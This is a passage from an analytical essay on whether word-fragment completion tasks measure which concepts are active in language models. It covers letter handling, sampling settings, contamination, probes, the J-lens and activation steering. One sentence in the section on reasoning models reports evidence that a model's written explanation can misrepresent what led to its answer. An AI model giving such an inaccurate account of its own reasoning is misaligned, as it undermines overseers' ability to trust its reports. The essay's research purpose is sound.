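| Target rate divided by baseline | 3 | 3 |

The story influenced both models' choices equally, so the difference between their rates of 54% and 30% doesn't reflect a difference in accessibility. Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because poor letter handling also shrinks the priming effect. Dividing by the baseline does, as long as the story doesn't change how well the model handles letters. But ratios become very unstable when the baseline is low. If the baseline is 2%, one extra hit in 100 responses raises the baseline by half.

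The same problem can affect two conditions within one model. Suppose the models handled the letters correctly in 80% of items at the early position in Rob's story and 60% at the late one, and chose the target in 65% of correctly handled items at both. The target rates would then be 52% and 39%, exactly as de Langis and colleagues reported. The two target rates alone can't rule out such a large drop in letter handling, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

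A more direct control is to count only valid completions, much as Koopman and colleagues divide by the number of items each person completed. This gives the second term of the product, but it doesn't always measure choice alone. Suppose a model finds "dishes" in the story 30% of the time and always spells it correctly. Otherwise it comes up with a different word, which fits the blanks half the time. Then 65% of all answers are valid, and DISHES accounts for 46% of those, although the model found it in only 30% of attempts. Researchers should therefore publish both terms as well as the overall rate.

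### Doing a different task

A model may also misunderstand its task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, studied this with the N-back task. Earlier researchers had concluded from GPT-3.5's scores that its working memory was limited to about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis had models name the letter they were comparing with the current one, which revealed which task the models were actually doing.

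Given instructions for 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B found the right letter only 9% of the time. It consistently compared each letter with the one immediately before, as in 1-back. Even after a full demonstration, it gave 1-back answers a higher probability than the correct ones. Gemma 2 27B followed the 2-back rule after a demonstration, but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. When the researchers inserted 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it made more of them. Llama 3.1 70B followed the instructions without a demonstration and found the right letter 99% of the time.

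The same could happen in word completion. A model might treat D _ _ _ _ _ as a request to find a word in the story that begins with D, and ignore the number of blanks. Researchers could test this by adding a word such as "drawers" to the story. DRAWERS has one letter too many, so a model that often writes it is probably searching the story instead of filling in the blanks.

Demonstrations can change the task as well as teach it. A model learns to look for answers in the story if the example answers come from their accompanying stories, and may learn to avoid the story if they don't. The example words can also act as primes. More instruction doesn't always help. When Hu and Lewis replaced the long demonstration with short practice sequences and feedback, Llama's accuracy at finding the right letter on 3-back fell from 93% to 62%.

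Presenting each item in a new prompt, as de Langis and colleagues did with their stories, prevents errors from accumulating across items. But it also gives the model no practice, and practice is one way psychologists make sure that people have understood the task.

### Asking for a word or measuring its probability

Even a model that understands the question may answer it badly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what models know about language. The direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompted method quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

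Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families both by prompting them and by directly measuring the probabilities they assigned to text. Direct measurement nearly always gave results at least as good as prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the question became more different from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad prompted answer isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Word completion is also a prompted task, so a model's failure to give the primed word is similarly weak evidence that the story had no effect on its predictions.

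Task demands are a bigger problem for small models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared demanding tests, such as producing an answer, with simpler tests of the same ability, such as choosing between given answers. The simpler tests usually gave better results, and the difference was significantly larger for smaller models in three of the four areas they studied. When they tested one model at different stages of training, its abilities appeared earlier on the simpler tests.

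Researchers could make word completion less demanding by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to DISHES and DRIVER as answers. They should not list the two words in the prompt, because that would prime both. This method can detect a preference that the model's written answers don't show, but the result depends on which competing word the researchers choose.

An apparently simpler method is to end the prompt with the letters DI and measure the probability of the rest of the word, but this can go badly wrong. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the text "natural language processin". The only reasonable next letter is G, but a small Llama 3.2 model gave it a probability of 0.002. "Processing" was always a single token in the model's training text, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" are good evidence that the word is not "processing".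 In English, ending a prompt with a complete word usually avoids the problem, but a word-stem prompt has to end partway through a word.

One solution is to take the model's probabilities just before the stem and consider only continuations that match it. Suppose that after Rob's story and the words "The first word that comes to mind is", a model gives "dishes" a probability of 0.006 and all other six-letter words beginning with D a total of 0.004. The target's share is 0.006/0.010, or 60%. Because the researcher does the letter matching, the first term of the product is 1 for every model.

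This is probably the best control for letter handling, but it changes the task, because the model never sees the letters and can't use them as a cue. It also requires the probabilities of many words, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Sampling settings and rival words

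When researchers count written answers, the result depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. The main setting is the temperature T, which changes each probability p_i to

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Lowering the sampling temperature can enlarge a priming effect without changing the model's underlying predictions. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most probable answers. Suppose that after a related story a model gives DISHES a probability of 0.5, DRIVER 0.3 and DOCTOR 0.2, and that after an unrelated story DISHES and DRIVER swap values. At a temperature of 1, the priming effect is 20 percentage points. At 0.5, the model writes DISHES 66% of the time after the related story and 24% after the unrelated one, an effect of 42 points. Near zero, it always writes the most probable word, and the effect is 100 points.

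Tuck and Verma ran Qwen3 with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. In widely used software, the penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so it could directly reduce repetition priming, though it might miss DISHES if the story has "dishes" in lower case.

De Langis and colleagues left all seven models at their default settings, which can differ between companies. To save computing resources, they also compressed the weights of the open models with more than 9 billion parameters. Some of the differences between the models could therefore come from how the researchers ran them.

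Researchers can remove most of these effects by setting the temperature to 1, turning off penalties and drawing many answers, though some companies don't let users change these settings. At a completion rate of 50%, 100 independent answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 2,500 give one of 1 point.

The model's choice also depends on the strength of the other words that fit. If the story gives DISHES a strength of 3 and the other words have a combined strength of 2, the model chooses DISHES 60% of the time. If the other words have a combined strength of 6, it chooses DISHES 33% of the time, even though the story has had the same effect on DISHES. Items with only one solution, such as the fragment for ASSASSIN, avoid this problem, but they usually need more letters. A model may then find the word from the letters alone, which leaves little room for priming.

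### Test items the model has seen before

Psychologists have published many of their test items with the expected answers. A model's training data may include the fact that COFF_ _ can become COFFIN, and that researchers use this item to study thoughts of death. If the model recognises the item, it may write COFFIN without any prime, which raises the baseline. It may also recognise the whole experiment and give the answer that the published theory predicts. The stories about Rob and other characters go back to a 1998 dissertation, but it is unclear whether any of the seven models was trained on them.

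New material is the best protection against testing a model on items from its training data. For one experiment, Hu and Levy took 222 sentences from news articles published in a single week of March 2023, almost certainly after their models' training data had been collected. New word-completion items have no human norms, though, so researchers have to test people again, and the items stop being new once they are published.

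Comparing two conditions can help when a model may have memorised the test material. Hu and Frank worried less about contamination because they were comparing two methods, and had no strong reason to expect memorised material to help one more than the other. The same argument works for two versions of Rob's story only if the model is equally familiar with both and hasn't memorised the answer so well that it writes DISHES every time.

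### The first word that comes to mind

For a model that answers immediately, "the first word that comes to mind" can fairly naturally be taken to mean the first word it writes. A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens first. It can list DOCTOR and DINNER, refer back to the dishes in the story, count the letters and then answer DISHES. This is much closer to deliberate recall in people than to an automatic response, and each word in the list can also prime the final answer.

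Reasoning also changes letter handling. In Tuck and Verma's experiment, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share of valid answers by 41 percentage points and the share of possible words it found by 21. For the largest Qwen3 model, the gains were 19 and 14 points. An improvement in word completion after reasoning could therefore come from either term of the product.

Turning reasoning off is the obvious control, but it can make a model too poor at spelling to test. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model found no valid words in 51% of the puzzles. Some models don't offer the option, and Tuck and Verma had no results for GPT-5-mini without reasoning. Limiting reasoning tokens is the nearest equivalent to giving people a time limit, but even a short passage of reasoning leaves room to list several candidate words.

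Researchers could instead read the model's reasoning and score the first candidate word in it. This would at least identify many cases in which the model searched the story. But Hu and Levy cite evidence that a model's written explanation can misrepresent what led to its answer, so the model may have used the story even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

Jacoby's exclusion instructions are another possible control. Researchers could tell the model not to use any word from the story and count how often it still writes DISHES. But unlike a person who has forgotten studying the word, a reasoning model can check each candidate against the story and reject DISHES every time, even if DISHES was its first candidate.

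## Do completions agree with other measures of a model's concepts?

If completion rates show which concepts are active in a model, they should agree with other measures of the same thing. Koopman and colleagues recommend this check for word completion in people. Researchers can compare a model's answers across different tasks and with its internal activations.

### Agreement between tasks

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) uses three tasks to estimate how similar 30 concepts (15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians) are to each other. In the first, people listed features of each concept, and raters then checked every feature against every concept. In the second, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the third, they rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. Distances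 estimated from one task explained 72% to 96% of the variation in distances from another, although the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from online workers in the United States.

GPT-3 was less consistent. Its similarity ratings explained less than half of the variation in the estimates from its other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable core of concepts, because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

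Most of the disagreement comes from the ratings, though. GPT-3's feature judgments and its choices between words agreed at 72%, the same as the lowest human figure. Its feature judgments also explained 89% of the variation in the human ratings, slightly more than the human feature lists did (84%). GPT-3 may simply have been bad at giving ratings from 1 to 7. The human figures may also be inflated, because 225 of the 435 pairs combine a tool with a reptile or amphibian, and any two tasks that separate these categories will agree fairly well.

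The difference between listing features and confirming them is more useful for judging word completion. GPT-3's lists contained 786 matches between a concept and a feature, but when Suresh and colleagues asked it about every combination, it confirmed 7,845. If those answers are right, the lists missed nine-tenths of the matches the model could confirm. As in Hu and Frank's tests, having to produce an answer can hide a model's knowledge, and completing a word fragment also requires producing an answer.

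Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more positive conclusion. They showed models example descriptions paired with words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. With 24 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers also measured how similar the model's internal activations were for different concepts. The pattern of similarities correlated with the pattern produced by 120 examples at 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The similarities also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word embeddings.

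These findings are compatible because Suresh and colleagues compared answers to different tasks, whereas Xu and colleagues compared activations within a single task and changed only the examples. Xu and colleagues use "context-independent" to mean that the structure hardly depends on which examples come first, so it could still differ in a rating task.

Answers in the word-finding task could also change while the model's knowledge stayed the same. When the only example paired the description with a random string, the model repeated the string. The more correct examples for other concepts the prompt included, the more often the model gave the right word instead.

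Neither study measured priming, so both are evidence about which concepts are available to a model, not about which are active during a particular story. The model's activations during that story are more direct evidence of which concepts are active.

### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe estimates whether a concept is present from the activations h at some position:

score = σ(w · h + b).

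Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and the function σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. A high score shows that the activations contain information correlated with the concept. As the N-back results showed, the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else the examples share, such as the word itself.

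Vocabulary readouts don't need labelled examples. At its last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may store information in a different format. A token can also rank highly just because the model is about to output it.

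Activation steering changes the model instead of only reading from it. Researchers add a vector v, which stands for a concept, to the activations:

h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the output changes and an equally large random vector has no such effect, then this direction influences what the model does. But a strong enough push can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so steering doesn't show that the concept plays the same part when nobody intervenes.

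### Concepts the model must not mention

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati used linear probes to test whether a forbidden concept stays active. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 136 requests involving 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They added an instruction to include white bears, not to mention white bears, or not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The two controls had either no added instruction or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

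The table shows the probes' average scores. Each row comes from the layer where banning the concept by name made the largest difference compared with no instruction, so the scores show the effect at its strongest.

| Activations used | No instruction | Told to include it | Banned by name | Banned by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Tokens linked to the concept | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
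| Last token only | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The high scores for concepts banned by name are easy to explain, because the prompt contains the name. On the tokens linked to the concept, the probes already scored 0.80 at layer 0 (apparently the embeddings), whether the instruction was to include or avoid the concept.

Banning a description instead of a name should be a better test because it leaves the name out, but the description still contains closely related words, such as "white" and "arctic". When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated this condition with a Mistral model, the effect was largest at layer 0. Averaging the embeddings of the related words is apparently enough to raise the score, before the model has combined them into the idea of a polar bear.

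Using the last token avoids some of this problem because it needn't be part of the name or description. But in the printed example, "Do not mention white bear." ends right after the name, while the instruction to include it ends with "in the description." The scores follow this difference in endings. Models told to include the concept scored 0.37, slightly below the 0.39 for no instruction, even though they were about to write about the concept. A measure of active concepts should not give that result. Ending every prompt with the same neutral sentence would be a fairer test.

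Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar the model's answers were to the concept. Average similarity was 0.275 with no instruction, 0.284 when the model was told not to mention the concept, and 0.395 when it was told to include it. In matched pairs, banning the concept raised similarity by 0.012 (p = 0.008), a tenth of the effect of asking for it. But banning an unrelated concept, such as flowers when the concept was white bears, raised the average more, to 0.299.

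This comparison isn't quite fair either, because only when the concept was banned did the researchers remove answers that named it. That probably explains why only 375 of 408 answers remain in that condition, and why none of them names the concept. With the unrelated ban, 12% of answers named the concept. If those answers had an average similarity of 0.45, removing them would lower the overall average to about 0.28, the same as when the concept was banned by name. Any prohibition may therefore produce the small shift in the output. The experiment is good evidence that probes can detect a forbidden topic in a prompt, but weak evidence that the concept stays active while the model writes.

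### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a stricter standard for calling a concept "accessible" than the one psychologists use in priming research. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The company's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to the part of brain activity that people can describe and control.

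Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for changes between layers. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one position affects the final activations there and at later positions. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The top tokens are those that the activations would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to say now or later. The average matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of that word in one particular text.

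In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activated "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component of the activations along the "spider" vector with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

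The lens can also show which concepts a word activates before any test item arrives. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, its readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". Spreading activation predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that related words probably have similar vectors. If the vectors for "shark" and "whale" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, activations that point exactly along "shark" will also score 0.6 of the maximum for "whale". Another procedure from Gurnee and colleagues finds a small set of vectors that together reconstruct the activations. "Whale" should appear in that set only if it accounts for part of the activations that "shark" doesn't.

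They also test suppression better than the probe experiment does, because they read the activations while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The concept almost never appeared in the readout without an instruction about it. It appeared in some trials when the model was told to ignore it, and in many more when the model was told to think about it. With the more direct wording "don't think about", it reached the top five at some point in nearly every trial. Mentioning a concept could be almost as effective as asking the model to focus on it, so the effect may come from the mention rather than from an attempt to suppress the concept.

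### Active concepts that don't affect the answer

In one copying test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while writing "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". "Orange" was the lens's top word in several layers, but the copied sentence was unaffected. The lens can therefore clearly detect a concept that doesn't show in the output.

Whether such a concept affects the model's output depends on the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout regardless of the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and changed its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish even after the replacement.

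Word completion could fall on either side of this divide. Asking a model for the first word that comes to mind resembles asking it for a report. Searching Rob's story for a word that fits D _ _ _ _ _ is more like finding the answer to a question in a passage, which the model could still do when Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position. A model might therefore write DISHES even if the concept isn't active in their sense.

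The task a model is given before a text also affects which concepts become active. In one experiment, a model received the same passage after different questions. "Past" appeared in the readout when the question was about when the events happened, but not when the model only had to predict the next word, even though its prediction was in the past tense. Telling a model before a story that it will have to complete words may therefore change which concepts become active as it reads.

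Another experiment suggests that a concept's activity may be less gradual than a completion rate implies. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations mostly represented one country or the other. If concepts generally behave like this, a rise in completions from 20% to 35% could mean that the concept was active in more of the trials, rather than somewhat more active in all of them.

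### Is this a better standard?

The J-lens has two advantages over a completion rate. Researchers can apply it before the test item appears, and they can change what it detects to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. In one set of experiments, swapping concepts worked best for those that had scored highly on the lens beforehand, so the readings and interventions gave consistent results.

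One objection is that the lens defines a concept by its effect on the model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's J-lens vector is the direction in which a small change raises that token's score fastest, on average across contexts. Some agreement between the lens and a completion task therefore follows from how the lens is defined. This objection applies less to the spider experiment because the model never outputs "spider".

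The lens also captures only a small part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the vector's variation. When they asked the model to name something from a category, swapping the J-lens part put the intended word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This supports the standard well if "active" means ready to be reported. But if it means represented in any form that can affect behaviour, the lens misses a lot, such as the model's running count of the characters in a line.

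The lens is also limited to naming single tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a model that needs the concept "black hole" to answer "event horizon", where the J-lens finds only "black". Their method has the model complete such first tokens into candidate phrases, then puts each candidate into a standard prompt and compares the resulting activations with the original ones. On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the right concept was among the top ten entries in some layer 37% of the time using the J-lens and 55% using a related lens, compared with 22% for an earlier method.

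The main difficulty was finding the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the right candidate to the list, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts. In a priming experiment, the researcher already knows the target, so this difficulty disappears, and the method could handle targets that a tokeniser splits into pieces. But the researcher would also have to score words such as "driver" in the same way, because reaching the top ten in any of many layers is a lenient criterion.

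In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) respond to work inspired by a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. They welcome the findings but point out that a transformer largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the contents of the human workspace. They also thought the estimate of about 25 active vectors at a time was high compared with the three or four items of human working memory, though later analyses suggest that these vectors make up only about six distinct ideas.

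The lack of sustained activity matters most for the claims about stories. To say that Rob's washing is "in focus" at the end of the story, researchers would have to find it in the activations at the last word, and that doesn't require a completion task.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the method works on at least one other model.

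### Testing word completion by steering

The most direct test of word completion would be to make a concept more active without using any word for it, then see whether completions shift toward that concept. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model named lightning when it came to report the thought, but didn't write the word earlier in its answer. Across 100 concepts, it reported the right one in most trials.

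To turn this into a test of word completion, researchers could add a vector for lightning while the model reads an unrelated story about a train, then give it L _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ to complete. They should stop steering before the letters appear, since steering during the answer could force the model to write the word. They should also avoid the J-lens vector, which by definition makes "lightning" more likely. A better vector would be the average activation on texts that imply lightning without naming it, minus the average for other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors this way for the unspoken steps in their reasoning experiments.

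The steering strength needs to be realistic, so researchers could measure how strongly the model represents lightning after a story about a storm that never uses the word, then steer to that level. They would also need a random vector of equal size as a control, and a count of valid completions in case steering makes the model worse at spelling. A second item, T _ _ _ _ _ _, would show whether steering also makes the related word THUNDER more common.

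| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| LIGHTNING and THUNDER both become more common as steering gets stronger | Completions respond to the concept |
| Only LIGHTNING becomes more common | The vector mainly carries the word |
| The model writes "lightning" even when the letters don't fit | Steering is forcing the output |
| Neither becomes more common, but the model names lightning when asked about its thoughts | Completions can miss an active concept |
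| Neither becomes more common, and the model can't name lightning | The steering failed, so the test is uninformative |

The first result would show that completions are sensitive to active concepts, but completion rates might also rise when the concept isn't active. To check this with Rob's story, researchers could remove the dishes concept from the model's activations after the word appears and before the letters do. Suppose steering raises LIGHTNING from 5% to 30%, but removing the concept only lowers DISHES from 52% to 49%. That would mean completions can reflect an active concept, but most of the DISHES answers come from something else, probably the model finding the word in the story.
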